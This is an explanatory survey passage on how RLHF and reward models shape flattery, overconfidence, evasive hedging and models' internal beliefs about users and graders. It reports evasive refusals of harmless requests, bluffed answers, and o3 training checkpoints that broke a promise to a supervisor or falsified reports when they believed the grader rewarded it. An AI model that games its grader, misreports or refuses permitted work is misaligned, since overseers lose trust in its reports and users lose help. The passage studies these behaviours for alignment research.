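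Human raters are a likely contributor to flattery in some commercial models, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as the main cause in general. To measure their share, a developer could train copies of one SFT model on the same pairs of answers. One copy would learn from the raters' actual choices, and another from the same choices, corrected wherever a rater had preferred agreement with a false claim. Any difference in flattery between the two would be due to the choices that were corrected. Because both copies would see the same answers, habits passed on by the models that wrote them would be much less likely to distort the result.

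## Confidence and hedging

Preference training can change how sure a model sounds as well as how often it agrees with the user. Raters may mistake a firm tone for knowledge, or find a hedged answer less useful because it leaves the decision to the reader. If the reward model learns either tendency, the policy will learn to sound certain whether or not it is right.

Raters can also teach a model to avoid hedging even if they don't dislike it. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models express uncertainty, found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Suppose raters see one answer of each kind and always choose the correct one. If the two answers' errors are independent, the unhedged answer wins about 73% of the pairs in which exactly one is correct. A reward model that can't identify the correct answer can still detect the hedge, and from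 those pairs it would learn to score unhedged answers about 0.97 higher. The policy can then get a higher reward by deleting "I think", even though this doesn't make its answers more accurate.

### Errors that people miss in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects which errors people notice. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some answers, the models were given a hidden instruction to respond authoritatively, and for others, one to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third judged how assertive the answers were. Changing the tone might also change the number of real errors, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

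The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing when they labelled the examples, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

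Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and quality. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, since a good answer may come across as more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality rating. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality.

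### From a slight bias to a large penalty

To find the stage of training at which overconfidence appears, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared three GPT-3 models in *Relying on the Unreliable*: a pretrained one, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF. When asked to indicate how sure they were, the first two used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF model did the reverse.

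The researchers then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that stated the answer plainly, with a confident phrase such as "I'm certain it's", or with a doubtful one such as "I think it's". They also counted confident and doubtful wording in the four preference datasets used to train the model.

| Wording | Average reward | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
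|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | – | – |
| Confident | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Doubtful | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Raters were slightly biased against doubt but did not favour extra certainty. In direct comparisons, they chose doubtful texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. They preferred plain texts to confident ones by 9%.

The reward model's preferences were far stronger. If the 9% is a margin in percentage points, it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.18 between plain and doubtful texts. The gap in the table is 5.89, at which the plain reply would win 99.7% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. Not all of that gap is a penalty for doubt, because confident phrases also scored 3.21 points below plain statements. The reward model may penalize any preamble to a simple fact, and stock replies about capitals are unlike most of its training texts.

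The raters' bias is also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases without checking whether the answers were correct, so raters may have rejected some texts that expressed doubt because those texts were worse. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so its choices may not come from people.

A model can gain users' trust without claiming certainty. In another experiment, 25 people saw the start of an AI system's reply to a hard question about a capital and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on confident ones. When the reply expressed doubt, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. So a model that merely drops its hedges will seem confident.

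Early overconfidence had a lasting effect on people's decisions. Other participants played 50 rounds and were told after each one whether their decision was right. In the first 20 rounds, one group saw five wrong answers worded confidently, and another saw five correct answers worded with doubt. In the later rounds, where the wording matched the answers' accuracy, the first group made the right decision 86% of the time and the second 98%.

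### How newer reward models treat doubt

Fein and colleagues set out how an unbiased reward model should rank answers on a task it can judge:

r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

This ordering gives a policy a reason to hedge only when it is unsure. Suppose hedging lowers the reward for a correct answer by a points and raises the reward for a wrong answer by b points. A policy that is right with probability p increases its expected reward by hedging if (1 − p)b > pa, or p < b / (a + b). When a and b are equal, hedging helps whenever the answer is more likely to be wrong than right. But if the reward model scores direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, b is negative and hedging never helps.

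The researchers tested which ordering reward models follow, using questions from four collections covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They compared replies beginning "The answer is" with replies beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones overall. The bias was strongest in mathematics, where one Skywork model scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time. The only exception in any collection was an Allen Institute model, which scored hedged wrong answers higher 62.6% of the time on questions with especially plausible wrong options.

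Adding the hedge to the correct answer could also make reward models score it below a wrong one, and on average it reduced their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points. The table shows this drop for each model, before and after the researchers removed a direction for hedging from its activations.

| Reward model | Penalty before removal | Penalty after removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
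| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The DeBERTa model, the one Zhou and colleagues had tested, had the smallest penalty of the five. It was already close to chance on some of these tasks, so it had less accuracy to lose and isn't necessarily less biased than the newer models.

The researchers found and removed this direction in the same way as the one for verbosity, by comparing hedged answers with direct ones. The models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. On questions where a reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly, it still scored the correct answer higher without a hedge, but where it ranked them wrongly, it now scored the hedged version higher on average. The reward models had evidently contained some information about their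 own reliability, which the general penalty for hedging had hidden.

As with verbosity, the direction is evidence that these reward models represent the wording, but not that they represent a rater who dislikes it. Fein and colleagues used a single stock phrase and did not train a policy on the corrected rewards, so we don't know whether the correction would make a chatbot express doubt at the right times.

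### Rewarding confidence only in good answers

When a well-calibrated model gives an answer with 70% confidence, for example, it is right about 70% of the time. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added confidence scores to the ends of answers and found that reward models favoured answers with high confidence scores over otherwise identical answers with low ones. This held for both answers that raters had chosen and answers they had rejected.

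The researchers corrected the bias in two ways, both within PPO, a standard algorithm for the last step of RLHF. One method, PPO-M, gives the reward model further training on copies of each answer with high and low confidence scores. Let R(c, high) be the reward for a chosen answer with high confidence, R(r, low) the reward for a rejected answer with low confidence, and so on. The loss for each pair is then

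−log σ(R(c, high) − R(c, low)) − log σ(R(r, low) − R(r, high))

which teaches the reward model to favour high confidence in chosen answers and low confidence in rejected ones.

The other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, m is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average and claims 90% confidence gains 0.8 points. An answer that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8 points if it claims 90% confidence, but gains 0.6 if it claims 20%.

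The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, calculated within groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Test | After SFT | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
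| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

Both methods reduced calibration error on all six of the paper's tests in this setting, with little effect on accuracy or on scores for general conversation. However, ordinary PPO also reduced it on four of the six, so these results don't show that RLHF consistently makes calibration worse. A model that always reports near-certainty will look better calibrated if it gets more answers right, and PPO had increased accuracy on all four of those tests.

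A lower calibration error also doesn't mean that the model's stated confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 58% of the time, both after ordinary PPO and after PPO-C (guessing would give 50%). PPO-C mostly lowered the model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike. A version of PPO-M adapted for DPO did better with a Mistral model. It reduced the calibration error on the same test from 17.7 points to 5.1, and correct answers had the higher confidence 62% of the time, compared with 57% for the original DPO model.

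Leng and colleagues' methods need no labels for which answers are true, which they present as an advantage. But this means the methods tie confidence to what raters preferred or the reward model scored highly. If a reward model gives the letter asking for antibiotics an above-average score, PPO-C will reward the policy for being confident about it.

Fein and colleagues tried their own method on a similar problem, adding "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and removing the corresponding directions. In one reward model, this raised the correlation between the preferred confidence level and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because the directions also carried useful information about correctness. Removing only half of each direction left that model's correlation unchanged.

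### Why a guess can beat "I don't know"

A model can learn to bluff even if no person rates its answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They blame the persistence of such answers on tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score, even when the chance of being right is only 1%.

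Silence can only be the better choice if wrong answers cost something. With a penalty of k points, a guess that is right with probability p earns on average

p − (1 − p)k

This is negative when k is greater than p / (1 − p). For the 20% guess, any penalty above 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25 points, makes "I don't know" the better answer. To make a model answer only when it is more than t sure, the penalty should be t / (1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper lists 2 points for 75%, but by its own formula that penalty gives a threshold of 67%.)

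Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question, as some exams do, so that a model can adjust to it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as the grader and can give partial credit, but its rubric may still favour an otherwise fair answer that contains invented facts over an admission of ignorance.

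Benchmarks affect a model only if its developer trains it to do well on them or uses them to choose between versions. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often scores answers the same way during training. A model trained this way may behave as if its raters disliked doubt, even though a program did all the scoring.

The argument explains bluffing better than it explains missing hedges. A program that checks only the final answer scores "I'm not sure, but 14 March" the same as "14 March", so it gives a model no reason to leave out the hedge. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested do provide a reason to leave it out.

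The penalty for wrong answers has to be larger with human raters because they miss some errors. Suppose raters catch only half of all wrong answers and reward the rest as if they were correct. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.4k points on average, so the penalty k must exceed 1.5 points to make not answering the better choice. That is six times the penalty needed when raters catch every error.

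*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies the penalty during training. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, so the model should abstain when its chance of being right is below λ / (1 + λ). The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help (a 50% threshold) and 100 for medical diagnosis (a 99% threshold). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

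### When evasive answers win

A penalty that stops a model from bluffing can also stop it from giving answers that are probably right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 9, and saying nothing scores 0. A model that is 80% confident then loses an average of 1 point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it does better to say nothing. Human raters can create the same incentive without an explicit penalty if they punish offence or visible mistakes much more than unhelpfulness.

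In Anthropic's early work on harmlessness, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and chose the more harmful of two answers at each step. Training then treated the other answer as the better one. An evasive reply is rarely the more harmful of the two, so it would usually count as better however little it helped. The researchers acknowledged that this method explored bad behaviour thoroughly but was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

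They had collected judgments of helpfulness separately. Reward models trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at predicting judgments of the other, which means they tended to favour the wrong answer. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of judgment largely fixed this problem, but the assistant was still evasive.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. Once a user had made an objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They concluded that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness in response to harmful requests.

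"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" replaced human judgments of harmlessness with a language model's judgments based on written principles. The aim was an assistant that would explain its objections instead of dodging the question. Crowdworkers who evaluated the finished models were also told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This instruction narrowed the gap in harmlessness scores between an older assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless and one trained only to be helpful, so some of the older assistant's apparent advantage had depended on what raters were told to value.

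People don't always reward evasion. In a separate experiment on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error while another rated overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other error, and much more than a factual mistake. The requests were for summaries, product descriptions and household advice, where answering carried little risk of offence. Movva and colleagues found that visitors to LMArena, who ask their own questions, also strongly disliked refusals.

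A model may also be cautious about harmless requests. When Hosking and colleagues asked for a sloe gin recipe, Llama 2 warned that making it might be illegal and that some recipes contained toxic ingredients, then suggested buying an alternative. Cohere's Command gave a recipe. When given a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, Llama 2 began to explain how to make the drink, so it was able to help. This single example doesn't show that raters taught Llama 2 to be this cautious.

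Vagueness is a less obvious form of evasion because the model appears to answer. A rater can point to a false statement but may not notice when a vague answer leaves out something useful. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* often gave higher scores to vague answers that people did not prefer. Automated graders can also encourage vagueness if they check only for false claims.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, penalizes captions that hedge too much. Each caption may contain some uncertain phrases without penalty, and longer captions may contain more. Every further phrase multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to about 61%. The allowance is necessary because the penalty counts phrases regardless of whether the doubt is justified.

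### Telling warranted doubt from evasion

If a model's doubt is warranted, it should appear more often on questions the model would get wrong. One way to check is to let the model abstain, then ask the same questions again and require an answer. If most of the forced answers are wrong, the model had good reason to abstain.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested a model with and without the option to abstain. The training reward was 1 for a correct answer or an explicit admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could earn full marks by never answering, so this reward could teach evasion. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in a test of factual knowledge, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell only to about 18%, while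 wrong answers fell from roughly three-quarters to 27%.

Hedging in ordinary use is much less informative. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Given one wrong answer and one right one, a reader who relied on the models' wording to identify the wrong one would succeed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

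Some questions lacked the information needed to identify their subject. When models answered these anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, yet they hedged their wrong answers about as often as they did on complete questions. They pointed out the missing context or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers. Either is more useful than a general "I may be wrong", because the user can supply what is missing.

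Hedges can help users when they mark contributions that are actually wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared two ways of adding hedges to an AI system's contributions to a shared task. When the researchers hedged only the contributions they knew were wrong, people's acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct contributions. When the hedges depended on the system's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct contributions. Acceptance then fell by similar amounts for the hedged errors (15.8 points) and for correct contributions overall (18.4 points), though neither change was statistically significant. Raters who see mostly misplaced hedges have little reason to reward them, even if they would value accurate ones.

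Comparing a model's expressed doubt with its accuracy can miss cases where the model can answer correctly but avoids doing so with a particular user. A researcher could look for these cases by asking about the same fact in conversations with different stakes. For example, the researcher could ask whether antibiotics act on flu, first as a quiz question and then in the role of a patient who wants a prescription. If the model gives a plain "no" in the quiz but a vague answer to the patient, uncertainty about the medicine doesn't explain the vagueness.

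## What trained models represent about their users and graders

If a model answers a question plainly in a quiz but vaguely when a patient asks it, it may have inferred that the patient wants comfort. Or it may have learned to soften its replies to worried-sounding messages without inferring anything about the writer. The inference would be an assumption the model represents internally, while the habit would exist only in its behaviour. Probes and steering can help distinguish the two.

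### Asking a model about its user

The easiest way to find out what a model assumes about a user is to ask it. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) showed language models people's messages and asked them to give three likely descriptions of the writer, with a probability for each, before replying. In one message, a delivery worker admitted to parking in spaces reserved for pregnant women and other shoppers, and asked whether this was really so bad. GPT-4o gave a 50% probability that the writer was annoyed by needless restrictions, 30% that the writer knew it was wrong and wanted reassurance, and 20% that the writer resented rules in general.

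When the messages were about personal problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions, appearing in 12–16% of them. When the messages came from ordinary chatbot conversations, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

Free-text descriptions are hard to compare, so Cheng and colleagues also asked for scores from 0 to 1 on nine fixed dimensions. Five come from a psychological classification of the support people seek from one another. They added the other four because they suspected these were linked to flattery. The table shows the researchers' predictions and the average scores for three kinds of message.

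| The user... | Predicted effect on flattery | Posts by people at fault in a conflict | Cancer questions based on a false belief | Ordinary chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wants emotional support | more | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| wants companionship | more | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| wants to belong to a group | more | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| wants information and guidance | less | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
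| wants practical help | less | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| wants validation | more | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| is right | more | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| knows more than the model | more | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| wants objectivity | less | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The cancer questions most resemble the flu patient's request because each contains a medical mistake. Yet the models gave the users who asked them an average score of 0.72 for being right, compared with 0.51 for people at fault in a conflict. The models were much better at distinguishing right users from wrong ones on trivia, where the average was 0.78 when the user suggested the correct answer and 0.25 when the user suggested a wrong one. A model may therefore go along with a patient's mistake because it hasn't detected it, whatever it assumes about the patient's wish for comfort.

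The models' scores roughly matched those of three annotators, who scored 90 messages on the same dimensions. When the annotators had scored one message high and another low, the largest models ranked the two in the same order about 72% of the time.

But a model's statement about its user may not describe what produced its answer. Asking the model to state its assumptions first can also change the answer, and in some cases replies became more flattering. So Cheng and colleagues examined the model's activations.

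### Reading the assumptions with a probe

They used two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each message, they averaged the model's activations at one layer over all the tokens, which gives a single long list of numbers, h. A linear probe then predicts the score on one dimension as

predicted score = v · h + b

Training picks the list of weights v and the constant b that best reproduce the scores on about 8,000 messages. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the predicted score rises as the activations move along it.

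On new messages, the larger model's probes accounted for 64% of the variation in scores on average, and 91% for emotional support. When one message scored above 0.7 and another below 0.3, these probes ranked the two correctly 81–85% of the time, depending on which language model had supplied the scores. The smaller model's probes did so 72–81% of the time.

Many of the scores came from a different model than the one being probed. If a probe can predict Gemini's scores from Llama's activations, those activations carry enough information to reproduce Gemini's judgment, but Llama may not have made the same judgment itself. The larger Llama's own scores were the easiest to predict from its activations, while the smaller Llama's own scores were the hardest to predict from its activations. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the smaller model was bad at scoring.

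A probe can also succeed by picking up on words. In a talk about probes for users' wealth, Viegas (2024) gave the example of a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" and is classified as wealthy. The probe may have detected the model's inference about the owner, or only the model's representation of an expensive car. A probe for emotional support could also respond to words like "worried" and "please" in the flu patient's message.

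As a partial check, Cheng and colleagues added a sentence to 300 messages telling the model to assume that the user was, or was not, seeking emotional support. They did the same for the other dimensions. Although the two versions contain nearly the same words, all but two of the 63 probes gave significantly higher scores to the version that affirmed the assumption. The probes therefore respond to more than the presence of a phrase, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

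### Steering the answers

To test that, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote its answer:

steered activations = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative α weakens it. A language model then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on ELEPHANT's three kinds of flattery: validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's premise.

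Each dimension had seven probes because the researchers combined two Llama models with several sources of scores. For five of the dimensions, the table shows how many probes had a statistically significant trend as α increased.

| Steering towards the assumption that the user... | Validation | Indirectness | Acceptance of the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants emotional support | up in 7 | up in 7 | no significant trend |
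| knows more than the model | up in 6, down in 1 | up in 6, down in 1 | down in 1 |
| is right | up in 2 | down in 1 | up in 3 |
| wants information and guidance | down in 7 | up in 2, down in 1 | down in 6 |
| wants objectivity | no significant trend | up in 6 | no significant trend |

The results are clearest for the assumption that the user wants emotional support. Strengthening it made the answers more soothing and less direct with every probe, and weakening it did the opposite. Steering the models towards assuming that the user wants information made them less soothing and more willing to question a premise. These trends are based on rank, so they show that a score kept moving in one direction but not how far it moved. Overall, the models' acceptance of premises changed little.

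Cheng and colleagues expected a model to flatter less when it assumes the user wants objectivity, but this assumption made answers more indirect with six of the seven probes. They suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and therefore more direct. An objective answer to a personal dispute may also weigh both sides, which the test can count as indirectness. The researchers left this assumption out when they combined the results for those expected to reduce flattery, so the combined results make the original predictions look more accurate than they were.

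The surprise also shows that a direction's name can be misleading. Researchers name a direction after the question they asked, but it may stand for something else that tends to occur in the same messages. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may capture correlated features of wording, or that the real cause may be another, unidentified state of the model. If the direction for emotional support mostly reflected emotional language, steering along it could make the answers warmer even if the model did not represent what the user wanted.

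They also asked the steered models to state their assumptions again. The stated scores moved the expected way for 17 of the 27 probes on the larger model and only 15 of the 36 on the smaller one. If each steering direction controlled a single assumption behind both the answers and the stated scores, the answers and scores should have moved together more often.

Some evidence suggests that the assumptions come before the flattery. Cheng and colleagues also trained probes on flattery itself, similar to the directions Yang and colleagues used to score training data. Steering with these probes reduced flattery about as well as steering with the assumption probes, but the answers' scores from a general reward model fell by more than half in the worst case, compared with about 10% for the assumption probes. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that flattery partly depends on assumptions about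 the user. The reward model has its own biases, so its scores are only a rough measure of what else the steering damaged.

Steering had weaker and less consistent effects on factual errors. In trivia questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, steering towards objectivity made the models more likely to go along with it. On the cancer questions, only two dimensions had a significant effect on how well the models corrected the patient, and both effects were small. Cheng and colleagues point out that steering can't supply missing medical knowledge. For the flu patient, weakening the assumption that the user wants comfort might produce a less warm reply that still recommends antibiotics.

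### Comfort from a person and from a machine

Cheng and colleagues next investigated where these assumptions come from. They suspected that models learn from human conversation what a question usually means, then apply that meaning to people who want something different from an AI system than they would from a person.

To test this, they wrote 48 pairs of questions with GPT-4o's help. In each pair, one question asks for information and the other implicitly asks for reassurance, for example by saying that a headache is "probably nothing, right?" Crowdworkers chose whether each question called for information, esteem support (such as validation or reassurance) or emotional support (such as empathy or comfort). One task was to judge what the person asking wanted, and the other was to imagine asking an AI system the question and choose what they would expect from it.

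For questions that implicitly sought reassurance, people chose esteem or emotional support 94% of the time in the general task and 58% when they imagined asking an AI. On 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the figures were 68% and 54%. People expected an AI to offer less comfort and more information, but the models still gave these messages high scores for validation-seeking, averaging over 0.72.

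However, the two tasks differed in more than the presence of an AI. People don't always expect to receive what they seek, and a lonely user might want comfort from a chatbot without expecting any. A further experiment used more closely matched questions. Annotators scored 90 varied messages on the nine dimensions, with each message described as either a "message" or a "user message to an AI". The annotators again saw more demand for information and practical help when the recipient was an AI, and they also thought the writer was less likely to be right.

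Even with an AI, people chose esteem or emotional support more than half the time on both sets of questions. A model that assumes the user wants reassurance would often be right on these questions. It would go wrong by assuming this too often, or by giving reassurance at the expense of the facts.

This explanation traces the wrong assumption to human conversation rather than raters' choices. It fits Yao and colleagues' finding that pretrained models already gave weight to users' claims, but Cheng and colleagues didn't compare models before and after preference training. The models whose assumptions they studied had all been through later training stages, so the match with human expectations can't show when the assumptions arose.

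The ELEPHANT scores that Yang and colleagues measured also rose sharply during SFT, which suggests that pretraining isn't the only cause of flattery. A model may learn from human conversation that an anxious question calls for comfort, but learning to answer as a chatbot seems to make it more flattering.

### Earlier work on users' characteristics

Most earlier studies looked more at who the model took the user to be, such as a man or a woman, than at what the user wanted. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several open chatbots. Their analysis suggests that these directions help cause the chatbots to treat users differently, though they warn that other cues in a conversation can easily confuse the measurement.

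A model's belief about a user can be wrong, and a probe trained on the user's true attributes may then miss that belief. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore inferred a model's "revealed beliefs" from the assumptions in its answers. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, the answer reveals a belief that the user lives in Japan.

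Researchers trained one language model, called a decoder, to read another's activations and answer questions about the user. On real conversations, the decoder for an 8-billion-parameter Llama matched that model's revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. Asking Llama directly gave the correct gender 56% of the time.

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the decoder was right 47% of the time, compared with 26% when the model was asked an open question and 6% when it was asked a multiple-choice one. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models improve. This is a problem for any method that starts with a model's own statements, although a model may be more likely to comment on a user's wish for reassurance than on a user's gender.

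Their work also shows why reading and steering need separate tests. A decoder that read one middle layer identified users' characteristics about as well as one that read every layer. But when the researchers used the single-layer decoder to change the activations, its reading changed much more than the model's behaviour did. The decoder that used every layer was much better at changing behaviour.

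Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, built the test for steering into the training. One copy of a model reads a conversation, and a learned map A compresses its activations h into 128 numbers, v = Ah. Another copy sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether the user's income is low, middle or high. A learned map B adds the compressed information to that copy's activations:

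h′ = h + Bv

Training adjusts A and B until the copy that hasn't seen the conversation answers as the model would after reading it. The 128 numbers must therefore hold information the model can use.

On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with this compressed information changed 78% of the model's answers about the user. Steering the full activations in the usual way changed 21%, and steering with a random direction changed 13%. Edits that targeted one characteristic also changed answers about the others 37% of the time on average. Editing the user's apparent intentions changed how readily the model refused requests, so the information affected more than the model's answers about the user.

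Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial cues, such as an added sentence that reveals the user's gender or income, can do poorly on natural conversations. On Llama, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar sentences but only 0.43 on the model's inferences from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. Cheng and colleagues trained their probes on many messages from real people, which should help, but their check with added sentences used artificial cues.

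Holmov and colleagues averaged over all the conversations to find each model's "default user", which was similar across the three models they studied. This user was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning, though the models were confident only about the good intentions. The researchers think the conversations they averaged probably shaped this result, and they had no information about the models' raters, so the default user may not resemble the average rater.

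### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

A model can also learn what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model that gets high rewards is not necessarily reward-seeking, since it can get them through habits alone.

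Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it often produces the right behaviour. If the grader rewards honesty and the developer wants honesty, a model that follows either will be honest. The researchers had to make the grader and the developer disagree, then see which one the model followed.

Researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, that described what the grader rewards. They didn't put this information in the prompt because a capable model might recognize the test or disbelieve the claim. The documents didn't show any AI model acting on the information, so the model couldn't simply imitate an example.

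Changing only the belief about the grader would leave the result ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. So each set of documents gave the grader one preference and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, the opposite one. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. For a behaviour f, the measure is

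gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three longer kinds of task, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version's training was less effective, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

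They then applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then needed that tool to finish a programming task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. The table shows how often each copy of the model broke its promise.

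| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The model's belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied its odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In another test, where the model could falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, the belief again made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

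Learning that the grader rewarded finishing did little to change the late checkpoint's behaviour, since it had broken the promise about as often before it learned from any of the documents. But after it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Højmark and colleagues see this as a warning that a model may stay honest only as long as it believes that the grader rewards honesty.

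Training might have made the model more responsive to authority in general. To check this, the researchers tested four checkpoints on 14 sets of tasks, using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The size of the increase varied between tasks, and on some it was uncertain.

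### How far the grader results reach

These checkpoints came from a run focused on capabilities and had received no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often the o3 that OpenAI released would break a promise. Safety training might reduce such behaviour, but it may not prevent a model from learning what a grader rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that training a small open model to follow written principles slowed or limited what it learned from graders that rewarded the opposite, but didn't stop the learning.

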